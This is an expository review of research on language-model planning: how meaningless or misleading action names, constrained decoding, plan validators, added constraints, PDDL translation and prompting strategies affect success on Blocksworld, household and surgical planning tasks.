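In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gave Qwen 2.5-72B the same 40 Blocksworld tasks five times, first with the original names for facts and actions, then with a growing share of them replaced by meaningless tokens. The model never refused to answer. Its plans were valid 67.5% of the time with the original names, 62.5% with a quarter of the names replaced, 47.5% with half, 37.5% with three quarters and 40.0% with all of them.

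Since the tasks stayed the same, the drop from 27 valid plans to 16 must be due to the names or chance. The sample is too small to draw many conclusions about the steps in between. Qwen 2.5-72B clearly benefited from meaningful names, but it still solved 40.0% of the tasks without them. That figure may slightly overstate the model's ability, because the tasks came from a pool that included some whose goal was already met at the start.

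Debnath and colleagues trace the extra failures to both malformed and inapplicable actions. An inapplicable action violates a precondition, but a malformed one may only mean that the model miscopied an unfamiliar name.

Corrêa and colleagues ran a much larger test on their 360 tasks from eight domains. They replaced every name with a random string and gave each model the complete rules in PDDL.

| Planner | Solved with original names | Solved with random names | Loss |
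|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best classical planner | 234 | 234 | none |

Of three generations of OpenAI's models, the first solved no tasks, the second, GPT-4.1, solved a few but only when the names were meaningful, and the third, GPT-5, solved 152 without meaningful names. Gemini 3.1 Pro doesn't need them either, since it came within three tasks of the best classical planner when every name was a random string. Corrêa and colleagues think that training for reasoning probably explains GPT-5's improvement.

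Better planners do not always rely less on meaningful names. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 solved nearly the same number of ordinary tasks, but removing the names reduced DeepSeek-R1's total by more than three times as large a percentage. Gemini 2.5 Pro's total also fell by a smaller percentage than GPT-5's, although GPT-5 was a much better planner. The size of the drop also depends on the domain. DeepSeek-R1 went from 19 solved tasks to 3 in Blocksworld, but only from 38 to 34 in Spanner.

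Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it regularly recognised four of the eight domains from their structure. For example, it identified Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, with every name replaced. Recognition did not visibly help, since its total fell by seven in both groups, from 104 to 97 in the four domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the four it never recognised.

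Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote considerably more reasoning when random strings replaced the names in the tasks. It sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens, which may be why it failed a few of the tasks it had solved with the original names. This fits the claim that meaning helps, but a model that used meaning instead of checking should have done far worse, because random strings have no meaning.

Meaningless names may do no harm in some settings. In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025) asked models to write programs that solve any task in a domain, and compared the original names with labels such as "o1" and "p2". Some programs guided a search by estimating how promising each state was. With the labels, these programs solved at least three more problems in three of the ten domains, and at least three fewer in two. Other programs chose each action directly,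 and these did better with the labels in one domain and worse in two. Each result comes from a single program selected from many, so luck could account for much of the difference. The labels were also short and tidy, which makes them easier to copy than random strings.

### Names with the wrong meaning

A new name can also have a meaning unrelated to the task. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) gave 300 four-block puzzles to QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length. It solved 96% with the original names and 35% in Mystery Blocksworld, a version by Valmeekam and colleagues in which "pick up" becomes "attack" and "on top of" becomes "craves".

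Kharlapenko and colleagues then tried 14 other sets of names, and the success rate ranged from 5% to 47%. The model did worst when the new names came from a single topic, such as a court case or the gardening year, or suggested actions that undo each other. Unrelated names lowered the success rate less. Apparently, names that suggest a second coherent story interfere with the model's use of the rules.

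They also altered the model's internal activity. Adding random noise where the early layers processed the renamed words improved its results, which suggests that the words' ordinary meanings had been hurting its performance. Over a long reasoning text, the model's internal representation of "attack" grew more similar to its representations of the other words that stood for picking up. When the researchers averaged these late representations across all the sets of names and inserted the averages early in the reasoning, accuracy rose further, by up to about ten percentage points for some sets.

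These experiments come closest to showing how reasoning helps. As the model works through the rules, it gradually replaces a word's everyday meaning with the word's role in the task. The same shift occurred when the researchers fed QwQ-32B's reasoning to the model it was built from, so the ability seems to predate QwQ-32B's special training. That training made the model write enough text for the shift to happen.

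In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, Obadinma and Zhu (2026) looked for the limits of this ability using names chosen to mislead. The table shows how often two reasoning models produced a successful plan.

| Model and task | Original names | Random names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, Unlock | 83% | 73% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1, GTO | 97% | 94% | 29% |
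| DeepSeek-R1, Blocksworld | 89% | 56% | 33% |
| o4-mini, Unlock | 93% | 57% | 16% |
| o4-mini, GTO | 100% | 94% | 60% |
| o4-mini, Blocksworld | 92% | 44% | 40% |

On Unlock, DeepSeek-R1 scored 10 percentage points lower with random names and 69 points lower with misleading names. On Blocksworld, the two kinds of names lowered o4-mini's score by almost the same amount, so misleading names are not always much worse than random ones.

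DeepSeek-R1 could work out what the names meant when that was all it had to do. Obadinma and Zhu gave it the renamed GTO tasks and asked for the ordinary meaning of each name. It got most of them right, including in versions where its plans had usually failed. When the researchers rewrote the tasks with its translations, it planned well again. The model therefore had what it needed to solve the renamed tasks, but it did not translate the names before planning.

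This is the best evidence so far that models follow the meaning of words instead of checking the rules, although another explanation also fits. Obadinma and Zhu suggest that DeepSeek-R1 may have tried to check the rules but lost track because it had to translate and plan at once. On GTO, its reasoning contained about 4 expressions of self-correction, such as "wait", with the misleading names that usually made it fail, about 34 with those that seldom did, and 61 with the original names. This suggests that the model had stopped checking. On Blocksworld, however, the corresponding figures were 43, 68 and 45, so its reasoning contained about as much self-correction with the most damaging names as with the original ones.

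Comparing each invalid step in the failed plans with the everyday meaning of its name could distinguish the two explanations, which success rates cannot do. If a model follows meaning, its invalid steps should make sense when the names have their everyday meanings, whereas if it has merely lost track, its errors should be unrelated to the names.

### Two results that seem to conflict

Corrêa and colleagues found that the strongest model they tested plans almost as well without meaningful names, but Obadinma and Zhu found that changing names can ruin a strong model's plans. The choice of models explains part of this conflict. Both studies tested DeepSeek-R1, and both found that it planned worse after renaming. Obadinma and Zhu did not report results for any Gemini model, so these studies don't show how well Gemini 3.1 Pro would plan with misleading names.

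The rest of the difference comes from the new names themselves. A random string only removes information, so a model that can work from the rules alone loses little. A misleading word adds false information, which the model has to override each time it reads the word. The results for QwQ-32B support this explanation, since they range from 5% to 47% depending on the words, even with the same model and the same set of puzzles.

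There is therefore good evidence that meaningful words help most of the models tested. GPT-4.1 needed them on hard tasks, but the best models since then do not, at least when the prompt contains all the rules. It remains unclear whether models ever rely on meaning instead of checking their plans. If they do, it is probably only some models, and only when the words alone suggest a convincing story, because a model that generally relied on meaning this way could not have solved 231 tasks made of random strings.

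Ordinary users seldom meet misleading names of this kind, because people usually choose names that others will understand. But a word can have a special sense in one workplace, and a name can conflict with its rule by accident, as when the surgical prompts paired "suture of small bowel lesion" with a description of measuring the stomach pouch.

### When the rules are not in the prompt

Every renaming test includes the complete rules because the task can't be solved without them. If an experimenter renamed the steps of the leak test and left out the rules, a plan might read "attack, forgive, feed, summon", and even an expert surgeon could not put those steps in order. In the block-stacking tasks, names are redundant because the rules contain everything they convey. In the surgical experiment, the prompts contained no formal preconditions, so the model often had to rely mainly on the name "clamp"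 to draw on whatever it had learned about clamps.

Following the meaning of words is therefore partly right. A model can use the meaning of "inject dye" to retrieve a precondition, that the bowel must be clamped first because dye runs off down an open one. Another model might put the two steps side by side because they often occur in the same paragraph. That also uses meaning, and the finished plan may look the same. Both methods would fail if the names were replaced with arbitrary ones.

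A simple decomposition shows what the renaming tests leave out. For any one rule,

P(violation) = P(not recalled) · P(violation | not recalled) + P(recalled) · P(violation | recalled).

When the prompt states the rule, a model almost never fails to recall it, so renaming tests measure only how often the model breaks a rule it has been given. Gemini 3.1 Pro seems to do this rarely enough to write valid plans of several hundred steps. Its score doesn't measure how often it would fail to recall an unstated rule.

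Evidence from other tasks suggests that recall is often the harder part. Models that leave eggshells unwashed would have to recall a rule that recipes seldom state. GPT-5.6 Sol usually noticed when a laboratory protocol lacked a step but was much worse at supplying the right step. But recall is not the only problem, since the agents that skipped lookups had the manual in their prompt, although they were smaller or cheaper models than the best planners.

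Surgical planning needs an experiment that keeps the names and tests separately whether the model knows the rules and whether it applies them. Researchers could ask a model to list the preconditions of every step and then, in a fresh conversation, to write the plan. If it lists the clamp as a precondition for the dye but puts the dye first in the plan, it failed to apply a rule it knew, as the diagnosis of semantic proximity requires. If the clamp is missing from the list, the model lacked the rule or could not recall it, and adding the rule to the prompt might be enough to fix the plan.

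## What it means to constrain a planning space

Li and colleagues call the surgical models' planning space under-constrained. The leak test phase is short enough that we can count the plans in this space and how many of them each kind of rule removes.

### Counting the leak test

The list in the surgical prompts has 46 step names, including the empty "null step". With repeats allowed, a model can write 46⁴ = 4,477,456 different four-step sequences from it. The list for the leak test has seven steps, which allows 7⁴ = 2,401 sequences.

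To follow the rules, a four-step sequence must contain the tube, the clamp, the dye and the inspection once each, because all four are required. These steps have 24 possible orders. The printed dependencies put the clamp before the dye and the dye before the inspection, which leaves four orders, one for each position the tube can take.

| Four-step sequences | Number |
|---|---|
| All sequences from the 46 names | 4,477,456 |
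| Containing a step that is not on the list | 4,475,055 |
| Listed steps only, but a required step is missing | 2,377 |
| All four required steps, in a forbidden order | 20 |
| All four required steps, in a permitted order | 4 |

The last figure depends slightly on how one reads the rule that core steps may not return after the last inspection. If the rule also bars placing a tube for the first time after that inspection, three orders remain. Under either reading, only two of the orders really test the join.

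The list removes every sequence that contains an intrusion, which is more than 99.9% of the space. Nearly all the remaining sequences have omissions or order errors. Narrowing 4,477,456 sequences to 4 takes about 20 halvings. The list accounts for 11 of them, and the rules on required steps and order must account for the other 9.

These counts treat all sequences as equally likely, which they aren't for a language model. Let p(π) be the probability that a model writes plan π, V the set of valid plans and L the set of plans that use only listed steps. The model's success rate is p(V), the sum of p(π) over all valid plans. If a program blocks everything outside L and keeps the remaining probabilities in proportion, the success rate becomes

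p(V | L) = p(V) / p(L).

If plans that depart from the list were excluded, a model that writes a valid plan 30% of the time and keeps to the list 60% of the time would write valid plans 50% of the time. A model that already keeps to the list every time would not improve. The size of a planning space therefore does not determine how well a model plans. Calling the space under-constrained explains a failure only if the model puts much of its probability on plans that the missing rule would exclude.

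### Four things called constraints

Researchers use the word "constraint" for at least four things:

- **Telling the model the structure.** The prompt contains lists or rules. Every sequence remains possible, but the probabilities shift. The surgical step lists worked this way, and they raised the scores of all eight models.
- **Blocking forbidden output.** While the model writes, a program sets the probability of forbidden continuations to zero.
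- **Checking the plan.** A validator looks for violations in the finished plan, and the model or another program repairs them.
- **Adding demands.** The user states a further condition that the plan must meet.

Telling, blocking and checking leave the set V unchanged and make the final plan more likely to lie in V. A new demand changes V, usually by shrinking it. If a hospital requires the tube to go in first, only one of the four permitted orders of the leak test remains, but the model can still write all 2,401 sequences. The claim that constraints help models plan can therefore hold for a rule the software enforces but not for one the model has to satisfy by itself.

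### Blocking forbidden steps

*Meta-Ctrl* (Yidou-Weng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) steers a model with finite automata. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed set of states. It reads a sequence one item at a time, updates its state after each item, and accepts or rejects the sequence at the end. An automaton for the leak test would reject an injection in any state where the clamp is off and let the plan end only after a proper inspection.

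If α stands for "the finished plan satisfies the rules", the system chooses each token x_t according to

p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}, α) ∝ p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) · p(α | x_1, …, x_t).

The first factor on the right is the language model's ordinary prediction. The second is the probability that the finished plan will satisfy the rules if it continues from this token. This probability is zero when every continuation breaks a rule, so the system never enters a dead end. Computing it exactly requires summing over all possible continuations, so Yidou-Weng and colleagues estimate it with a much smaller statistical model trained on the language model's own output.

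They also use separate automata for the format of the text and for the actions. A single automaton covering both would need 350 million states and 107 terabytes of memory for a typical household task, while the two together need 57,000 states and 1.6 gigabytes.

The table shows results for Llama 3 8B, a small open model, in two simulated homes. "Runs" is the percentage of plans the simulator could execute to the end, and "goal" is the percentage that achieved the task.

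| Method | VirtualHome, runs | VirtualHome, goal | BEHAVIOR, runs | BEHAVIOR, goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 23.6 | 21.3 | 16 | 10 |
| Only the format enforced | 97.3 | 1.4 | 20 | 12 |
| All rules enforced, dead ends blocked | 87.5 | 81.7 | 85 | 33 |
| All rules enforced, with the estimate of future success | 97.7 | 90.4 | 89 | 34 |
| Same rules, searched without a language model | 93.1 | 83.8 | 77 | 31 |

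Enforcing only the format made the VirtualHome plans almost perfectly executable but almost useless, because the model wrote the shortest acceptable output. In a related test, the model listed intermediate goals instead of actions. When asked to turn on a light, it gave only one condition, that the person be next to the light. The person was already there, so the output caused no error, but the light stayed off.

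The last row shows that the automaton accounts for most of the success. A plain search through it, without a language model, reached the goal in 83.8% of the VirtualHome tasks. Adding the model raised this by about seven percentage points, mainly because it chose sensible objects and orders. The model can also lower the success rate. When the task in BEHAVIOR was to list intermediate goals, the search alone succeeded 52% of the time and the full system 36%.

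To train the small statistical model, Yidou-Weng and colleagues had Llama write plans without any rules. In about 10⁸ tokens of these plans, the actions for sleeping and for plugging in an appliance never appeared, though some of the benchmark's tasks require them. The prompts were variations on the benchmark's format, not the test tasks, so the result does not show how often Llama would plug in a lamp when a task calls for it. But it suggests that generating many plans and keeping the best one would fail on some tasks. Blocking can still produce the missing step, because the automaton treats every continuation without it as a dead end.

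### Legal moves without progress

Blocking only illegal steps is a much weaker constraint than steering towards a goal. The 8-puzzle shows this. It has eight numbered tiles and a gap in a three-by-three tray. A move slides a neighbouring tile into the gap, and the aim is to put the tiles in numerical order.

Schepanowski and Ling (2025), in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, gave 50 random puzzles to GPT-5-Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5-mini and Llama 3.1 8B. In one condition, a program gave the model the current board, its previous move and a list of all legal moves. The model picked a move, the program carried it out, and the process repeated. None of the models solved any of the puzzles. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier board in every run, and Gemini did so in 92% of runs. GPT-5-mini usually continued until it reached the 50-move limit. It averaged about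 47 legal moves per puzzle, which reduced the tiles' total distance from their places by only about six squares.

The moves were executable but never formed a valid plan. Requiring legal moves rules out very little in this puzzle, because the gap always has two, three or four neighbours. Even if a player never undoes the last move, the number of legal sequences triples with every two moves, so a puzzle that needs 20 moves has tens of thousands of them. In the leak test, by contrast, the rules on order and required steps almost determine the plan. *Meta-Ctrl* also includes an estimate of whether a step still leads to the goal, which the list of legal moves lacks.

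But the score of zero makes the models look worse at planning than they were. A run ended as soon as a board repeated, yet the model was given only the current board and its last move, so it had no record of the boards it had already visited. Asking for one move at a time also discarded any longer plan the model had made when choosing the previous move. GPT-5-Thinking solved 30% of the puzzles when it was shown three worked examples of a search method and wrote out whole solutions. It reached 68% with up to three more attempts, each continuing from the last good board and supplied with the length of the shortest solution and a note on what had gone wrong.

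The same model did better when it had to work out the legal moves itself. The models tested dated from 2025 or earlier and worked without code, though a short search program can solve any 8-puzzle almost instantly. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how well current models can plan, but it clearly shows that guaranteeing each step is legal does not guarantee that the plan reaches its goal.

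### Checking and repairing the plan

A validator can report an error to the model, or a program can fix the error directly. In *GAVEL*, Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) compared these approaches on 100 long household tasks from BEHAVIOR-1K, such as fetching things from closed containers and operating appliances. The reference plans average 12 actions.

The system represents the home as a graph, with rooms, objects and the robot as nodes and relations such as "inside" or "holding" as links. Each of the nine actions has up to four kinds of precondition: the robot must be near the object, the action must be possible with that object, the gripper must be free or holding the right thing, and any container the object is in must be open. The program applies the plan to the graph one action at a time and stops at the first unmet precondition.

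Many violations indicate which step would fix them. If the robot tries to grasp a cup from across the room, the program inserts a step that moves it to the cup. If the cup is in a closed cupboard, the program has the robot go to the cupboard and open it first. The program also requires the robot to close the containers it has opened and to switch off dangerous appliances, and it detects when a plan omits these steps.

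| Treatment of Qwen3-8B's plans | Tasks solved | Average number of plans requested |
|---|---|---|
| No checking | 41.2% | 1.0 |
| Errors reported to the model | 76.4% | 2.7 |
| Errors repaired from the graph | 76.2% | 1.0 |
| Repaired from the graph, the rest reported to the model | 91.8% | 1.5 |

Reporting errors and repairing them worked equally well for this model, but repair needed no further calls. For the smaller Qwen3-4B, repair worked better (67.7% compared with 55.4%). A weak model evidently cannot always fix a mistake even after a program has pointed it out.

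Stronger models gain just as much. Wang and colleagues combined several household tasks into single instructions and tested four models on 100 of these. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 24.6% alone and 99.2% with the full system, and Claude Sonnet 5 went from 38.6% to 99.4%. The average planning time hardly changed for either model, so the graph must have repaired nearly all the errors without the model having to replan. Most of these errors were apparently small and mechanical, such as a missing step to walk somewhere, open something or close it again. The low scores without checking therefore reflect the simulator's strictness more than the models' grasp of the tasks.

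But the graph can't replace the language model. Wang and colleagues also tested a planner that only compares the current graph with the desired one and derives actions from the differences. It solved 60.2% of 500 combined instructions and failed on exactly the 199 that needed an appliance to change something. The difference between a dirty plate and a washed one doesn't show that the robot should run the dishwasher. The language model supplied that step, and the graph ensured that each step could run.

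With Qwen3-8B, the full system solved 92.6% of the same 500 instructions. Of 38 remaining failures, 21 came from misidentifying the objects in the instruction and only 5 were plans that could not run. A validator cannot catch misidentified objects because it checks the plan against a task description that is already wrong.

### Adding demands

*Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* introduces CoPE, a benchmark that adds one sentence to familiar planning tasks. In one example, a red block sits on a blue one, with a yellow block beside them, and the goal is to put the blue block on the red one. The added sentence requires the robot to move the yellow block immediately after moving the red one, which lengthens the plan from four steps to six. The rule is easy to follow, but a solution remembered from similar puzzles no longer works.

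The table gives the number of Blocksworld tasks solved, out of 100. In the last two columns, the models translated each task into PDDL and a classical planner did the planning.

| Model | Plans, no added sentence | Plans, one added sentence | Translates, no added sentence | Translates, one added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98 | 59 | 97 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 92 | 48 | 65 | 39 |
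| DeepSeek-R1 | 91 | 54 | 69 | 40 |
| Qwen3-32B | 61 | 28 | 16 | 16 |

Adding a one-sentence rule reduced the number of successful plans from these models by between 40% and 54%. The effect was larger when the names in the task were placeholders such as "action3" and "object1". With these placeholders, Gemini 3 Flash solved 88 tasks without an added rule and 25 with one. The best models may not need meaningful names for standard puzzles, but even a strong model solves far fewer when the names and a rule are both unfamiliar.

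Some of the added sentences are not constraints in the ordinary sense, because they replace a fact about the starting position or the goal. In the example with three blocks, one such sentence places all of them on the table, although the description has just put red on blue. Another replaces the original goal of reversing the stack with "you'd like to have all three blocks on the table". Each shortens the correct plan from four steps to two. A model may fail here because it doesn't treat the new sentence as overriding the old one, which is more a problem of interpretation than of planning. Some tasks have no solution once the sentence is added, but models sometimes invent a plan anyway.

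Even so, the results are a reason not to read too much into the surgical experiment. Its step lists supplied missing information, whereas the extra text in CoPE adds a condition to satisfy.

### Leaving the search to a classical planner

When a task is translated into PDDL, the language model describes it formally and a classical planner searches for the steps. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), cooperating language models write the description and revise it using error messages from a validator. A planner then solves the formal problem, and another model translates the solution into ordinary language.

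With this system, GPT-5.4's success rate rose from 49% to 100% on a logistics task and from 33% to 100% on Mystery Blocksworld. Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97% of the tasks from the same collection with or without the planner, so some models no longer need the planner for the search. Neither model gained much on scheduling meetings or planning trips, which mostly involve satisfying several conditions at once, with few actions that depend on one another.

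Let M be the real task and M′ the language model's formal description of it. A correct planner returns only plans that are valid in M′. Whether those plans are also valid in M depends on how well M′ matches M. An inaccurate M′ can allow plans that are invalid in M or exclude valid ones.

If M′ is too strict, the planner finds nothing or rejects plans that would work. This failure is at least visible, because the planner reports that it has found no plan, and the system can then ask the model for a correction. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery task in which the model declared the package, the truck and both locations but forgot the road connecting them. The description was correct PDDL, but the truck could not move. Such errors are common in small models. Llama 3.1 8B wrote readable PDDL for 76.3%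 of the tasks, but the planner could solve only 9.7% of those. After the model was trained further on correct translations, the planner could solve 80.1% of the readable ones.

If M′ is too loose, nothing signals an error. Suppose a model writes the careless description of the leak test, in which the goal is only "dye injected" and "join inspected", and neither step has a precondition. A planner that searches for the shortest plan will return just those two steps, in either order. The plan leaves out the tube and the clamp because nothing in the description requires them. A language model planning directly might well have included both, since accounts of the test mention them. A classical planner uses only the description, so any precaution missing from it will probably be missing from the plan as well.

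Experts' descriptions can be incomplete too. Yidou-Weng and colleagues gave a classical planner the PDDL descriptions from the VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR benchmarks. The planner found a plan for nearly every problem, but only 47.2% of the VirtualHome plans and 13% of the BEHAVIOR plans reached the goal in the simulator. Where a description didn't match the simulated home, the planner returned what the researchers call "confidently wrong plans".

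CoPE shows the same weakness. The sentences it added to tasks reduced Gemini 3 Flash's success about as much when a planner did the searching as when Gemini planned by itself, because the translation often failed to capture the new rule. It helped to translate the original task first and then edit the translation to account for the new sentence. With this method and up to three rounds of error correction, Gemini solved 76 of the 100 Blocksworld tasks.

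### Who writes the rules

Once someone has written the rules, enforcing them takes little time or programming. *Meta-Ctrl* takes about three seconds to build its automata for a task and then generates text as fast as the unaided model. Moving the system to a different language model required changing fewer than 100 lines of code.

Writing the rules takes far more work, even for a simulated kitchen. VirtualHome's prompts describe the objects fully enough for the automaton to take 82% of the preconditions from them, compared with 24% in BEHAVIOR. Yidou-Weng and colleagues filled the gap with a public catalogue of which objects open, switch on or soak up water, and added several rules of their own, such as that a bucket needs no opening because it has no lid. The resulting automaton still rejected 17% of the benchmark's own reference plans. For CoPE, three trained annotators wrote the added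 sentences, and each sentence also needed a correct version in every formal language.

La Malfa and colleagues show that language models can write much of this themselves, but somebody then has to check the result. Checking takes nearly the same expertise as writing, because the dangerous errors are missing rules, and nothing in the text indicates that they are missing.

In surgery, the experts also have to agree on the steps. For *A Delphi Consensus of the Crucial Steps in Gastric Bypass*, Kaijser, van Ramshorst and colleagues (2018) identified 68 surgeons who performed such operations in the Netherlands and invited them all to rate 73 steps of the operation. Thirty-eight took part. After two rounds of questionnaires, the panel agreed on 29 key steps and 13 advisable ones. It did not try to agree on their order, because surgeons may perform them in different sequences.

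The ratings eliminated a step in making the stomach pouch that is essential to the operation. Kaijser and colleagues suspect that the surgeons found it too obvious to rate highly. The panel also did not count closing the Petersen space as standard care, or testing for leaks as a key step, whereas the Strasbourg scheme makes each a separate phase. The 29 Dutch steps were meant for training, but an automated planner that took them as its complete requirements would skip part of making the pouch and never test the join for leaks.

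## When planning performance stops improving

Li and colleagues write that surgical planning "quickly saturates" once the prompt names the current step, and they blame the under-constrained planning space. Performance saturates when it levels off below the maximum even as help, size or effort increases. Anyone who claims saturation therefore has to specify what is increasing and measure performance at several points.

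Researchers also use "saturated" in a nearly opposite sense, to describe a benchmark on which scores are close to the maximum. Gemini 3 Flash solved nearly all the PlanBench tasks that La Malfa and colleagues gave it, so a newer model could plan better and still score about the same on those tasks.

### Information, size, effort and generation

Studies of planning test how performance changes with the amount of information the prompt gives about the situation, the model's size and generation, and the effort it puts into an answer. Performance can stop improving with one of these factors while still improving with another.

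*Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) defines the minimum sufficient budget as the smallest number of reasoning tokens at which a model reaches 95% of its accuracy with no token limit and stays there at every larger budget. On two collections of routine mathematics problems, this was 256 tokens, the smallest budget tested. The harder AIME competition problems had no such budget because accuracy never settled.

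*The Depth Ceiling* (2026) reports that larger models could handle more branches when looking for a path through a network, but even very large ones managed only slightly longer paths. Model size may not be the obstacle to longer paths, since models that had discovered a working strategy in training could follow paths longer than any they had trained on.

Planning performance sometimes hits a ceiling because a system limits the length of its answers. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), a model wrote about 47 reasoning tokens for each step of the shortest plan, regardless of the plan's length. Its failures clustered near the upper end of the range of answer lengths, so a higher limit might have raised the ceiling.

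Across generations there is little sign of a plateau, since Corrêa and colleagues found a steep rise from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.

### A low ceiling without a curve

The surgical ceiling of 51.1% is the best score at one level of information. Lingshu 32B reached it after gaining 20 percentage points when the prompt named the current step. It gained another 20 when the prompt also listed the steps of each phase, and its score stopped rising only when the prompt added descriptions to those lists.

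The results also do not show that performance stops improving with larger or newer models. They cover at most two sizes per model family, which is too few to show a plateau. When given the current step, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL completed 13.7% of phases correctly. Its successor, Qwen3-VL, completed 47.3% at the same size, almost as many as the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL.

The scores were flat only across effort settings. Li and colleagues ran Qwen3-VL with and without its thinking mode, and no score changed by more than 0.3 percentage points in any condition, so it is doubtful that the thinking mode did much. Answers were also limited to 2,048 tokens, which leaves little room for working through a plan.

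### Heavier prompting and step-by-step acting

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested effort much more thoroughly. They wrote 50 tasks in ordinary language, including stacking blocks, delivering packages, distributing load among servers and assigning hospital beds. Ten of the tasks have no solution, and the other 40 need between 2 and 63 actions. The researchers used a hidden PDDL model to check whether each action was applicable and whether the plan reached its goal.

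The four models were GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, in versions from July and August 2024, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite, from early 2025. All were old when the study appeared in October 2026, and none was trained to reason at length. The researchers chose them because the prompting methods being tested were invented for such models.

Each model planned in advance using six prompting strategies. It answered directly, reasoned first (chain of thought), sketched subgoals (Plan-and-Solve), listed the constraints (Step-Back), or revised its own draft (Self-Refine). In the sixth strategy, Tree of Thoughts, it proposed several continuations, scored them from 0 to 10 and kept the best two. Each model also acted step by step using three agent designs. ReAct alternates reasoning with single calls to the environment, Reflexion adds a memory of lessons from malformed calls, and Critic has the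 same model review every proposed action. There were 1,800 runs in total. The table gives the percentage of solvable tasks that each combination solved.

| Method | Tokens per run, thousands | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Gemini Flash-Lite | Gemini Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1.5 | 12.5 | 57.5 | 25.0 | 45.0 |
| Chain of thought | 4.3 | 27.5 | 77.5 | 22.5 | 62.5 |
| Plan-and-Solve | 2.9 | 17.5 | 75.0 | 22.5 | 65.0 |
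| Step-Back | 3.0 | 20.0 | 57.5 | 20.0 | 57.5 |
| Self-Refine | 7.1 | 7.5 | 57.5 | 22.5 | 50.0 |
| Tree of Thoughts | 32.3 | 17.5 | 42.5 | 15.0 | 35.0 |
| ReAct (acting) | 25.6 | 7.5 | 40.0 | 12.5 | 32.5 |
| Reflexion (acting) | 28.7 | 7.5 | 35.0 | 12.5 | 27.5 |
| Critic (acting) | 45.1 | 0.0 | 35.0 | 10.0 | 32.5 |

Self-Refine used about 5 times as many tokens as a direct answer and Tree of Thoughts about 22 times as many, with no clear gain from either. Tree of Thoughts lowered the success rate of three models. Strategies that used fewer tokens may have helped. With chain of thought, GPT-4o solved nine tasks that it had failed when answering directly, and failed one that it had solved. No improvement remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, but with only 40 tasks, a gain had to reach 25 percentage points to remain significant. Success in advance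 planning varied more between models (17% to 61%, averaged over strategies) than between strategies (28% to 48%, averaged over models).

The best agent that acted step by step solved 40% of the tasks, compared with 77.5% for the best advance planner. Acting step by step should never be worse, because an agent can fetch the whole task with four calls, write a complete plan and then carry it out, and the call limit left enough room for every successful plan in the study. The agents queried the current state before only 7.3% of their actions, although the instructions advised them to do so when unsure. The critic could not query the state, and its rejections used up calls, so 15% of the runs with a critic on solvable tasks reached the limit.

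Violated preconditions caused 89% of the failures in advance plans and 84% of the agents' failures. Plans that ran to the end but missed the goal were much rarer. The models identified an impossible task in only 32 of 360 attempts, and declared a solvable task impossible only once in 1,440 attempts.

### Choosing what looks best now

Tree of Thoughts keeps the partial plans that look best so far. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) proves that this can fail badly no matter how many partial plans are kept. The proof applies to any planner that gives each possible step a in the current state s a score û(s, a) and chooses by that score alone.

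In the leak test, once the tube is in place, three steps remain, and each must be used once. Suppose a planner scores each step by how well it fits the aim of finding leaks, giving 0.9 to injecting dye, 0.7 to inspecting the join and 0.5 to clamping. A working test gets 100 points and anything else gets 0. The only order that works is clamp, dye, inspect. If the planner always picks the highest-scoring step left, it produces dye, inspect, clamp and gets 0 points.

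Beam search, which keeps several partial plans and ranks them by their total scores, does not solve the problem. If it keeps two plans, it drops clamping after the first round and loses the only valid plan. If it keeps four, the valid plan survives to the end, but every complete plan has the same total of 2.1, so the scores don't distinguish it from the others. If the menu included four other steps that score above 0.5, even a beam of four would drop clamping immediately. For any beam width B, Wang and colleagues construct a task with B + 1 wrong steps that score higher than the right one, so the search drops it. The reward M can be arbitrarily large, so the loss has no upper limit.

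Looking ahead means trying out continuations and judging a first step by where they lead. A planner that simulates all three steps finds that clamping can lead to 100 points and that the other two openings cannot. One that simulates only two steps sees 0 everywhere, falls back on the scores and injects the dye. Wang and colleagues also give a bound for such short-sighted lookahead. In a task of H steps, if the planner counts rewards only for the next k steps and no single reward exceeds R, there are tasks in which it loses at least

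R · ⌊(H − 1) / (k + 1)⌋.

With 21 steps and a lookahead of 3, that is five times the largest reward.

These are worst cases, and they depend on scores that ignore later steps. A model trained on many accounts of the leak test may score clamping highest because the accounts put it first, and then choosing the highest-scoring step works. A model that reasons before answering can also consider later steps before it commits to the first. Only experiments can show how often language models score steps without considering later ones, because the proofs establish only what can happen when they do.

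### Experiments with lookahead

Wang and colleagues tested the argument on questions that a model answers by following links through a network of facts, for example from a person to a birthplace to a country. The network always contained a path to the answer. They compared choosing one link at a time, beam search, simple lookahead and their own method, FLARE. FLARE simulates several paths, has a language model compare the outcomes, and uses the results to revise its estimate of the earlier choices. It then takes only one step before planning again.

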